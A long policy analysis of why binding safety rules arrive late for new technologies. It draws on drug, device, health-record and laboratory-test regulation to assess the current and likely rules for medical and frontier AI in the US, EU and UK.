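Safety rules arrive late partly because nobody yet knows enough to write good ones, and this is the only cause of the delay that is also a reason to wait. The other causes are that people already depend on the technology, rulemaking is slow, legal definitions don't fit, and those a rule would bind oppose it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

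David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, companies and users have organised themselves around the technology and want to keep it.

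Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised governments to make choices they could correct later, for instance by keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large systems. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

The dilemma assumes that using a technology eventually reveals its harms. That largely didn't happen with health record software, because nobody collected reports of incidents nationally. Hospitals came to depend on the software, but regulators learned little more about its dangers.

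Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, studies what he calls the pacing problem, in which a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through law. In his chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, eds., 2011), he argues that science has sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. His Carnegie Council essay, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), uses nanotechnology as an example. Some participants in discussions 15 years earlier had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but by then the United States still had no law written for it.

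The speed of technological change explains less of the delay in medical safety rules than the term "pacing problem" suggests. Doctors had used X-ray machines for almost 80 years before a federal performance standard applied to them, which was enough time to write rules for any technology, however fast it changed.

### How long does it take to write a rule?

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 rules from the start of formal work to the final text. They took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. FDA's four rules averaged seven years, compared with just over one year for the four from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The slowest was an FDA rule on the labelling that gives doctors prescribing information. The sample was small and did not represent all agencies or rules, and the agencies estimated the starting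 dates themselves.

Most of the rules took at least as long to reach a proposal as to go from proposal to final text. Complexity did not explain most of the variation in timing, since some minor rules took about as long as major ones. Officials also mentioned internal and White House reviews, and shifts in priorities when Congress gave an agency more urgent work. New presidents often ask agencies to delay rules left by their predecessors.

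At just over six years, FDA's design controls for medical devices took a little less time than the agency's average in GAO's sample.

Some agencies make rules much faster than others. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports that the median CMS rule takes just over a year, while the four rules that the workplace safety agency issued in the same period took an average of ten years after they were proposed. It attributes the difference partly to industry, which almost always resists workplace rules. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, puts more weight on procedure. It found that rules with large economic effects, which need a cost-benefit analysis and may face long White House reviews, took 41 per cent longer than average. The two explanations overlap, because an expensive rule gets more analysis and also meets more opposition.

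Procedure can explain a delay of several years, but not several decades. The DEA took more than 16 years just to propose the telemedicine registration that Congress ordered in 2008.

### Laboratory tests and a definition that did not fit

Congress wrote the 1976 device law for physical products that rarely change. Stern points out that, on a strict reading, a developer needs a new FDA submission for an update that makes its software's diagnoses more accurate. A legal definition that fits a technology badly can therefore hold back a safer product. It can also defeat a safety rule, as it did with laboratory-developed tests.

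A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. Laboratories pioneered testing for the BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, in this way. In 1976 such tests were mostly manual procedures that a hospital laboratory performed in small numbers, and FDA did not enforce device law against them. Companies later began to sell complex genetic tests nationwide from central laboratories. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, recounts FDA's attempts to catch up:

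- In 1992 FDA suggested in a draft document that it had authority over these tests. Laboratories objected, and FDA never finalised the draft.
- In 2014 it proposed to phase in regulation over nine years. A House committee told it to stop in 2016, and FDA left the matter to Congress.
- In 2020 the health department's own lawyers questioned whether FDA had the authority. Congress considered several bills to settle the question and passed none.
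- On 6 May 2024 FDA issued a final rule, with requirements arriving in stages over four years.

The FDA estimated that the rule would initially affect 79,114 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $12.6 billion and $79 billion over two decades. The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include the large testing companies Quest and Labcorp, sued within a month. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, sued in August, calling the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*.

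On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck the rule down nationwide. The law defines a device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine" or similar article, and Jordan held that these words cover physical objects, not professional services. A radiologist who reads an X-ray uses a device but does not make one. Jordan also reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have passed a separate law on laboratory quality in 1988 if the FDA already had power over the same tests.

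FDA had a good answer to the second point. The 1988 law governs how competently a laboratory performs a test, but not the test's clinical validity, which is whether the result is a reliable indicator of the patient's disease, so a laboratory can perform a test well even if the result is medically useless. Jordan ruled that it was up to Congress to fill that gap. The government did not appeal, and FDA formally withdrew the rule in September 2025, leaving most of these tests without federal regulation of their clinical validity.

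FDA's delay weakened its case. Jordan observed that if FDA was right about the law, the whole laboratory profession had been breaking it for nearly 50 years, protected only by enforcement discretion that the agency could withdraw at any time. He found that implausible. Decades of leniency had let the industry grow and had also made FDA's reading of the law harder to believe, so the entrenchment Collingridge described had occurred in the law as well as the market.

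Papagiannopoulos thinks FDA might have won before *Loper Bright*, when judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of the law. She adds that companies could use Jordan's reasoning to challenge FDA's authority over decision support software. That challenge would probably be harder, because the legal definition of a device excludes certain software functions by name, which implies that Congress thought other software could be a device.

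### The case for waiting

Rules can also harm people by keeping useful products from them. The best-known version of this argument concerns the 1962 drug law, which required proof that a new drug worked. American companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active substance not previously sold) in the five years to 1961, but only 76 in the five years to 1971, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

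In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman examined whether patients had gained from the 1962 law. He reasoned that if doctors had believed exaggerated claims before the law, demand for a new drug should have fallen over its first four years as they learned how well it worked. Demand barely fell, so he concluded that little money had been wasted on useless drugs. Expert ratings supported his conclusion, with less than 10 per cent of new drugs judged ineffective both before and after the law.

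Peltzman then used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs responded to demand, such as growth in prescriptions. He projected the model forward and attributed the whole shortfall after 1962 to the law. Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, summarises the results. Consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year.

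William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the individual drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States was well behind, a delay that critics called the drug lag. For example, British doctors could prescribe two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, to some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate the American alternative. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, when a single sceptical official could block them.

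In 1973 the FDA told the Senate that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. This claim was nearly circular, since the FDA decided what counted as proven. A year later Richard Crout, who ran its drug bureau, conceded that some drugs available abroad offered improvements.

In a 2017 study, Stern found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind waited about a third longer for approval than the devices that followed it, which penalises the company that takes the first risk. But Stern also found that approval was quicker once the FDA had published clear guidelines, so some of the delay came from having too few written requirements.

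An early rule can also lock in the wrong standard. The introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book describes how Congress tied pollution deadlines to a particular ozone standard, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. When the standard changed, the deadlines no longer made sense. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies an idea from finance to AI bills. Being able to postpone an irreversible decision is valuable to an investor because new information may show that the decision would have been a mistake. Likewise, a legislature that might get stuck with a bad rule can keep all its choices open by waiting.

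### Replies to Peltzman and the drug lag

Peltzman attributes to the law every missing drug that his model cannot otherwise explain. Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s, and new drug introductions also fell in England, France and Germany. Better science made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have done much of that testing without the law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

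Grabowski and colleagues still reject the FDA's claim that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, because most academic lists of major advances also show a decline. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, but Peltzman's method cannot isolate the size of that effect. An economist working for a government review panel concluded that the evidence was not enough to tell whether consumers had gained or lost overall.

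The lack of rules also harmed people. Before 1962 a company could distribute an unapproved drug to doctors for "research" with almost no supervision, and the doctors did not have to tell patients that it was experimental. According to Seidman, 624 of the Americans who received thalidomide this way were reported as pregnant. Ten women who took it from American sources early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. Congress also took almost six years to pass a medical device law after a government committee had linked devices to hundreds of deaths.

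Britain's earlier access to drugs also carried risks. Seidman notes that further side effects of practolol and oxprenolol emerged only after British patients had started taking them. Practolol's side effects included serious eye damage, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Wardell wanted to keep regulation but proposed releasing drugs earlier, at first only to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor the results.

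The drug lag argument is also limited to premarket review, which can keep a product from patients for years while the company gathers evidence. A duty to report injuries keeps nothing off the market, and a duty to disclose how a company tested its software causes little delay if the company has already done the tests. So someone could accept all of Peltzman's figures and still support either duty.

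Politicians may give more weight to victims they can identify. Seidman observes that a patient injured by an approved drug can testify to Congress, but nobody can identify the patient who died because a drug was never developed. The FDA's commissioner complained in 1974 that no congressional hearing had ever investigated a failure to approve a drug. Seidman expected this bias to produce too much protection for visible victims and too little for the rest. Patients injured by software usually go unidentified, so a bias that made drug regulation too strict could leave software regulation too weak.

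### Can courts, buyers and accreditors fill the gap?

Delays in rulemaking would do less harm if private pressure kept technology safe in the meantime. Marchant argues in the Carnegie Council essay that "soft law", meaning standards and codes that no government directly enforces, can have force. When an industry widely accepts certain principles, a court may hold a company liable for harm caused by ignoring them, and an insurer may refuse to cover a company that does so. Leading scientific journals will not publish stem cell research that breaks agreed standards.

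Such enforcement is uncommon, though. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. Marchant also concedes that companies are less willing to follow a guideline that reduces their profits.

Liability has worked poorly for prescription drugs. Seidman thought lawsuits against drug manufacturers were difficult to bring and concern for reputation was too weak to keep companies honest. In Latin America, where regulation was looser, manufacturers generally made broader claims for their drugs and disclosed less about the hazards than in the United States. Both lawsuits and reputation depend on someone linking an injury to the product, which is particularly hard with software.

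Purchasers can demand evidence before they sign a contract, but they do not always use it or have the skill to check it. Many hospitals, for example, have untested predictive models. The person who chooses a medical product is also rarely the one it might injure. Seidman makes this point about doctors, who choose drugs but neither pay for them nor suffer their side effects, and it applies equally to hospital committees buying software.

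Accreditation has more force when the law requires it. Clinical laboratories must have a certificate from CMS or accreditation from a body that CMS approves. They are inspected regularly and must show several times a year that they get the right answers on test samples. However, these checks cover the quality of the laboratory's work but not clinical validity, the gap that FDA's rule was meant to close. New York State does run its own approval programme for laboratory tests, and FDA had planned not to enforce some of its own requirements against tests approved there.

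### When does waiting buy knowledge?

The value of waiting depends on what regulators learn in the meantime. Suppose a diagnostic program is injuring patients, and a well-designed rule would prevent ten injuries a year. If regulators write the rule today, they have a 40 per cent chance of choosing a useless standard. The table shows the average result over ten years for this invented case, ignoring the cost of complying with the rule.

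| Choice | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|
| Write the rule now and never revise it | 60 |
| Wait two years and learn the right standard | 80 |
| Wait two years and learn nothing | 48 |
| Write the rule now, then correct it after two years of learning | 92 |

Waiting is better than adopting an unchangeable rule only if regulators learn something, and in this example they must learn it within four years. The best choice is Collingridge's, to act early in a way that can be corrected, but it is not always available. Premarket review, for example, may discourage a company from developing a product, and correcting the rule later does not bring that product back. There is more reason to wait when the effects of acting early cannot be undone.

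Delay produces knowledge when someone is collecting data on harm and will use it to choose a standard. FDA's study of recalls from 1983 to 1989, for example, showed that many failures began in design, which its manufacturing rules had missed. Once FDA knew that, further delay mostly postponed the remedy. When nobody is collecting data, delay also just postpones the remedy, because lawmakers will know little more in ten years than they do now. Starting in May 2025, the first stage of the laboratory test rule would have required laboratories to report injuries and other adverse events. The court struck down the whole rule, so Congress is now waiting without reports that could help it decide what to do.

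## Which binding rules apply to medical AI at the end of 2026?

No single law governs medical AI in the United States. The rules depend mostly on what a developer intends its software to do, so two products that use the same language model can be subject to very different legal requirements.

Most hospitals and clinicians now use AI, and so do many patients. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. Neither figure measures how often people act on the answers.

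| Kind of AI | Main binding rules in the United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inside authorised devices | FDA review, design controls, injury reports, cybersecurity | Review usually compares the device with an older one |
| Predictive tools in health records | Device law for some tools; the ban on discrimination | No compulsory label from 28 December 2026 |
| Note-taking and administrative tools | Privacy and malpractice law; some state laws | No federal test of accuracy |
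| Chatbots that patients use directly | Consumer protection law; some state laws | No FDA review of general-purpose products |

### AI inside authorised devices

By September 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive. This total counts FDA's decisions, so several versions of one product can appear separately. The first device on FDA's list is PAPNET, approved in 1995, which used a neural network to find suspicious cells on cervical smears. PAPNET had to go through full premarket approval, but about 97 per cent of AI devices have used the lighter 510(k) route.

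Makers of these devices have the same duties as other device manufacturers, including design controls and injury reports. Congress has added one provision that is especially useful for AI, the predetermined change control plan. It lets a developer make updates that FDA has agreed to in advance, without a new submission for each one. The plan has three parts:

1. The company describes the changes it expects to make.
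2. It sets out how it will develop and test each change, and what result counts as a pass.
3. It assesses the risks and benefits of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Suppose the plan for a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays lets the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95 per cent of cases in a specified test. If a retrained version passes, the maker can release it without asking FDA again. If the new version finds only 93 per cent, or if the maker wants it to detect pneumonia too, the plan does not cover the change. The maker generally keeps the test results in its own files, so FDA may not see them until an inspection.

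FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress authorised them only in December 2022, in the same spending law that made device cybersecurity compulsory.

The department's spokesperson also said FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a post by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, seems to contradict this. It reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, which FDA may not count as a generative AI device.

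A few generative tools have the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiologists' reports. The designation gives a company faster and more frequent contact with reviewers but does not allow it to sell the product.

### Predictive tools and note-taking software

Device law covers some predictive tools, and from 28 December the ban on discrimination will be the main federal rule for the rest.

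AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The Cures Act excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, and companies generally treat scribes as administrative. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said many companies are keeping to uses such as streamlining paperwork until FDA explains what it will require for other uses.

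An AI scribe can still injure a patient if it leaves out an allergy or records the wrong dose and the next doctor relies on the mistake. The doctor who signs the note is usually responsible for checking it. FDA once relied on clinicians in a similar way, as "learned intermediaries" who would catch errors in health record software.

### Chatbots and the TEMPO pilot

MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under FDA oversight. The legal definition of a device depends on intended use, and a company that sells a general-purpose assistant can say it does not intend the product to diagnose or treat anyone, even though patients use it that way. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

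Products with a narrower purpose can also avoid review. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personal wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to FDA.

FDA is also running a temporary pilot, TEMPO, that lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation for some products that it would normally review. Patients of one participant, Limbic, are receiving cognitive behavioural therapy through telephone calls with an AI voice agent that FDA has not authorised. The pilot could produce the kind of evidence that regulators lacked for health records, provided that companies report failures as well as successes.

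### FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. In its press release, FDA (2026) linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting innovative medical products to market faster.

The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software gives information without pointing to a decision, as a heart-risk score does. At the next level, software directs the user towards a particular action, such as going to an emergency department. More independent software acts under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent acts alone.

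Innolitics reports several of the paper's examples:

| What the software does | How independently it acts | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives information | Limited |
| Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs the user's action | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower than for stroke treatment |
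| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

A developer could not lower its product's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation. FDA would also consider how a long conversation might develop, since a chatbot can start with general information and end by telling a patient what to do. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure.

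The FDA suggests testing these products roughly as medical schools test doctors. No developer can try every question a patient might ask, so developers would first run the finished product through standard tests of skills such as recognising an emergency, calculating a dose and admitting uncertainty. They would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the software on real cases without showing staff its answers. The riskiest products might need a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start.

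FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this because a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also notes that companies would spend less before they had any revenue. Its argument is sound only if monitoring is compulsory and somebody acts on the results. FDA's experience with incident reports is discouraging on both points. The first patients to use a product would also bear the extra risk.

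None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page introducing the paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not finalise its guidance on change plans until December 2024.

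Covington also notes that the paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each position on the two axes would require, or how the axes relate to the three existing device classes. The first question matters most to a company deciding whether to enter the market, because a product that isn't a device doesn't need to be placed on either axis.

### Who should answer for errors?

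FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is over who should be responsible when a product is wrong. The responsible parties could include the company that built the underlying language model, the manufacturer that turned it into a medical product, and the doctor or hospital that used it.

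*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a doctor has no practical way to find, but weaker for faults that arise when a hospital installs the software badly, as apparently happened with computerised ordering in Pittsburgh.

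The telehealth lobby ATA Action also wants manufacturers to be accountable, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). Its other requests would give manufacturers more freedom, including change plans and joint federal and state "sandboxes", which let companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

Manufacturers had already resisted some of the duties that might follow. In an earlier consultation on AI devices, AdvaMed, which represents device companies, told FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could harm both safety and innovation, as MedTech Dive reported. It argued that the existing quality rules were enough. In the same consultation, the American Hospital Association asked FDA for monitoring standards for vendors and developers. So both groups supported monitoring in principle but opposed the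 version that would cost their own members the most.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts the two axes as a way to think about risk but opposes using them as a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria for placing a product on each axis, and for no cutoffs where a small difference brings a much heavier burden. These requests are hard to satisfy together, because a criterion clear enough for every reviewer to apply the same way usually creates a cutoff. Its objection to treating every product for patients as high-risk is stronger, because software that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is less dangerous than software that tells the patient to change a dose today.

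FDA holds that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even if another company built the model inside it. But that company may update the model without the manufacturer's agreement. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, which manufacturers could then cite in their applications. The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

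Hospitals that build their own AI fit poorly into this arrangement because they are both developer and user. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argued that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reported that three experts supported the plan, too few to indicate wider agreement.

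Models that hospitals build themselves resemble laboratory-developed tests, over which FDA claimed authority for decades before losing in court. A statute would avoid the risk of a similar loss. But a bad sepsis model endangers a patient equally whether the hospital bought it or built it, so any lower standard in a separate framework would need justification.

### State laws and the federal attempt to override them

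States have passed binding rules on AI in medicine faster than Congress. The table gives some of the main ones.

| State | In force since | What the law requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Clinics must label clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them | Action by licensing authorities |
| California | January 2025 | Only a licensed clinician may refuse insurance cover on medical grounds | Action by insurance regulators |
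| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must tell users that they are not human | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as able to provide mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Texas | January 2026 | Health providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care | Up to $200,000 per violation |

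The Illinois law is the strictest. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling and billing, but they need a patient's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. The law could apply to products in FDA's TEMPO pilot, because FDA's leniency does not suspend state rules on who may practise therapy.

California's rule on messages is easier to satisfy. A clinic can avoid the label by having a doctor review each message, and the law does not specify how careful the review must be. Disclosure also does little for a patient who has no other source of care.

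One of the first state actions over medical AI relied on an older consumer protection law. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn customers of the product's known risks. As with the fraud cases over health records, the state acted against what the company had told its customers, so a company that made no claim about accuracy would have been harder to pursue.

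The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a statute overriding them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the states' rules bind companies until Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. Rules on who may practise therapy may be harder to override than other AI laws, because states already license health professionals.

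### How Medicare enforces rules through a contract

Medicare's WISeR pilot shows how an agency can bind AI companies without issuing a general safety rule. The pilot began in January 2026 and is due to last six years. In each of six states, one company uses AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, including skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment.

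CMS's published terms allow the software to recommend a refusal but require a licensed clinician to make the decision. CMS can check the companies' decisions, adjust their pay based on the quality of their work and remove them from the pilot, so a company can lose money if it breaks the terms.

The same terms also give each company a reason to refuse treatment, because CMS pays it a share of the spending that its reviews avoid. The Texas records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest that the clinician's review has a real effect. They do not show whether the remaining refusals were correct, which would require comparing them with the patients' medical files.

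WISeR is a borderline safety rule. Its main purpose is to save money, but the requirement for a clinician also protects patients from losing necessary care. Patients can appeal a refusal but cannot enforce the contract. The duties apply only to the participating companies and end with the pilot. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans have a separate duty, in force since 2024, to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. CMS has explained that an insurer cannot meet this duty by relying on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances.

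### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a general law on AI, but its main duties for medical devices do not apply yet. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most diagnostic software.

The manufacturer of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep automatic logs and design the product so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must assign trained staff to that oversight. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

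These duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 August 2028. A system on the market by then will be exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. As with Europe's extensions for older devices, the exemption gives a manufacturer a reason not to improve its software.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements might never apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law would move these devices to a different part of the Act, where the requirements take effect only through later rules under device law. Supporters argue that device law already requires manufacturers to manage risk and document their testing. However, it covers training data and human oversight in much less detail.

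Two other European rules take effect sooner. Since August 2026, chatbot developers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, defines software as a product, so a patient injured by a software defect can claim compensation without proving carelessness. Whether patients can do so under American law remains unsettled.

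Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2025 its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission took evidence until February 2026 on whether existing law was adequate, how to monitor AI after sale and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians. Its recommendations bind nobody until ministers or Parliament adopt them.

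For now, regulations from 2002 govern AI devices in Britain. They leave much standalone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents.

England is stricter than the United States about AI note-taking tools. NHS England said in April 2025 guidance that a tool which uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. If it is, the supplier must register it with the MHRA. Both the supplier and the hospital must also prepare a safety case. An American hospital can install a similar product without either step.

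## What do these lags predict for binding AI oversight?

If the cases in the comparison table form a reference class (a set of past events similar enough to a new one to show how likely it is), the medical lags imply that a widely used technology has about a 59 per cent chance of getting a binding safety rule within five years and an 83 per cent chance within ten. These estimates are based on only three completed cases, and modest changes to the data change them substantially.

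### Working out the rate

The yearly rate is the number of cases that got a rule divided by the total years of waiting across all cases. Counting from wide use, design controls for device software took about 12 years, usability tests for health records took one year, and the transparency rule for decision support took at least one year. Premarket review of decision support has been pending for at least three years, so it adds three years but no completed case. The rate is therefore three rules in 17 years, or about 0.18 a year.

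Device cybersecurity is missing because it has no known date of wide use, and telehealth is missing because its rule came before wide use. Counting telehealth as a wait of zero would raise the five-year chance to 69 per cent.

If the rate (r) stays constant, the chance of a rule within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Over five years, rt is 0.88, so the chance is 59 per cent. This is less than five times the annual rate of 18 per cent because a technology can get its first rule only once.

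With only three cases, the rate could easily have been different by chance. The standard 95 per cent range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends by 17 years gives a range of yearly rates, which imply a five-year chance of between 17 and 92 per cent and a ten-year chance of between 31 and 99 per cent. The table shows how the estimates change with different cases or a different starting date.

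| Version | Rules | Years of waiting | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3 | 17 | 59% | 83% |
| Without device software design | 2 | 5 | 86% | 98% |
| Without health record usability testing | 2 | 16 | 46% | 71% |
| With device cybersecurity, at its maximum of 18 years | 4 | 35 | 44% | 68% |
| With premarket review of health records, still pending after 13 years | 3 | 30 | 39% | 63% |
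| Harm lag instead of adoption lag | 4 | 41 | 39% | 62% |

Device software affects the forecast most because it supplies 12 of the 17 years, and its starting date is a guess. The forecast also depends on which missing rules are counted. Adding only the pending case of premarket review for health records cuts the five-year chance by 20 percentage points, and someone who wanted a lower forecast could keep adding rules that never came.

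The harm lags also cast doubt on the constant rate. The formula implies that about two of the five cases should have had a rule within five years of the first documented harm, but the fastest took five years and three months. The formula fits better at ten years, by which point three of the five had a rule. Writing a rule takes time even when everyone agrees it is needed, so the chance of getting one in the first few years after a harm is probably lower than the formula suggests.

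The estimate also covers only a rule's arrival. Of the three rules behind it, ONC has since repealed one and reportedly weakened another.

### The rules that already bind AI developers

Part of the forecast has already come true for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT that people can use for almost any task. The medical count included disclosure rules that set no minimum standard of safety. If AI rules are counted the same way, the European Union has had a binding rule since August 2025 and California since January 2026.

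| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025 for new models, with fines possible a year later |
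| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with incident reports due within 72 hours and a disclosure of the company's owners | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Their framework must explain how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they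 must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

A company can be fined for breaking its framework, but it writes that framework itself. This resembles the usability tests for health records, which a developer could pass with bad results as long as it reported them. The penalty is also small. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

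Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, although employees can sue over breaches of its whistleblower protections. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. No penalty appears to have followed.

New York's law started out stricter than California's and moved closer to it. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York's law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting and publication rules, a feature California's law lacks, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In medicine, agencies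 that already had authority moved fastest, so New York may be able to tighten its requirements without another statute.

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first American law to require AI developers to have an independent auditor check their safety practices.

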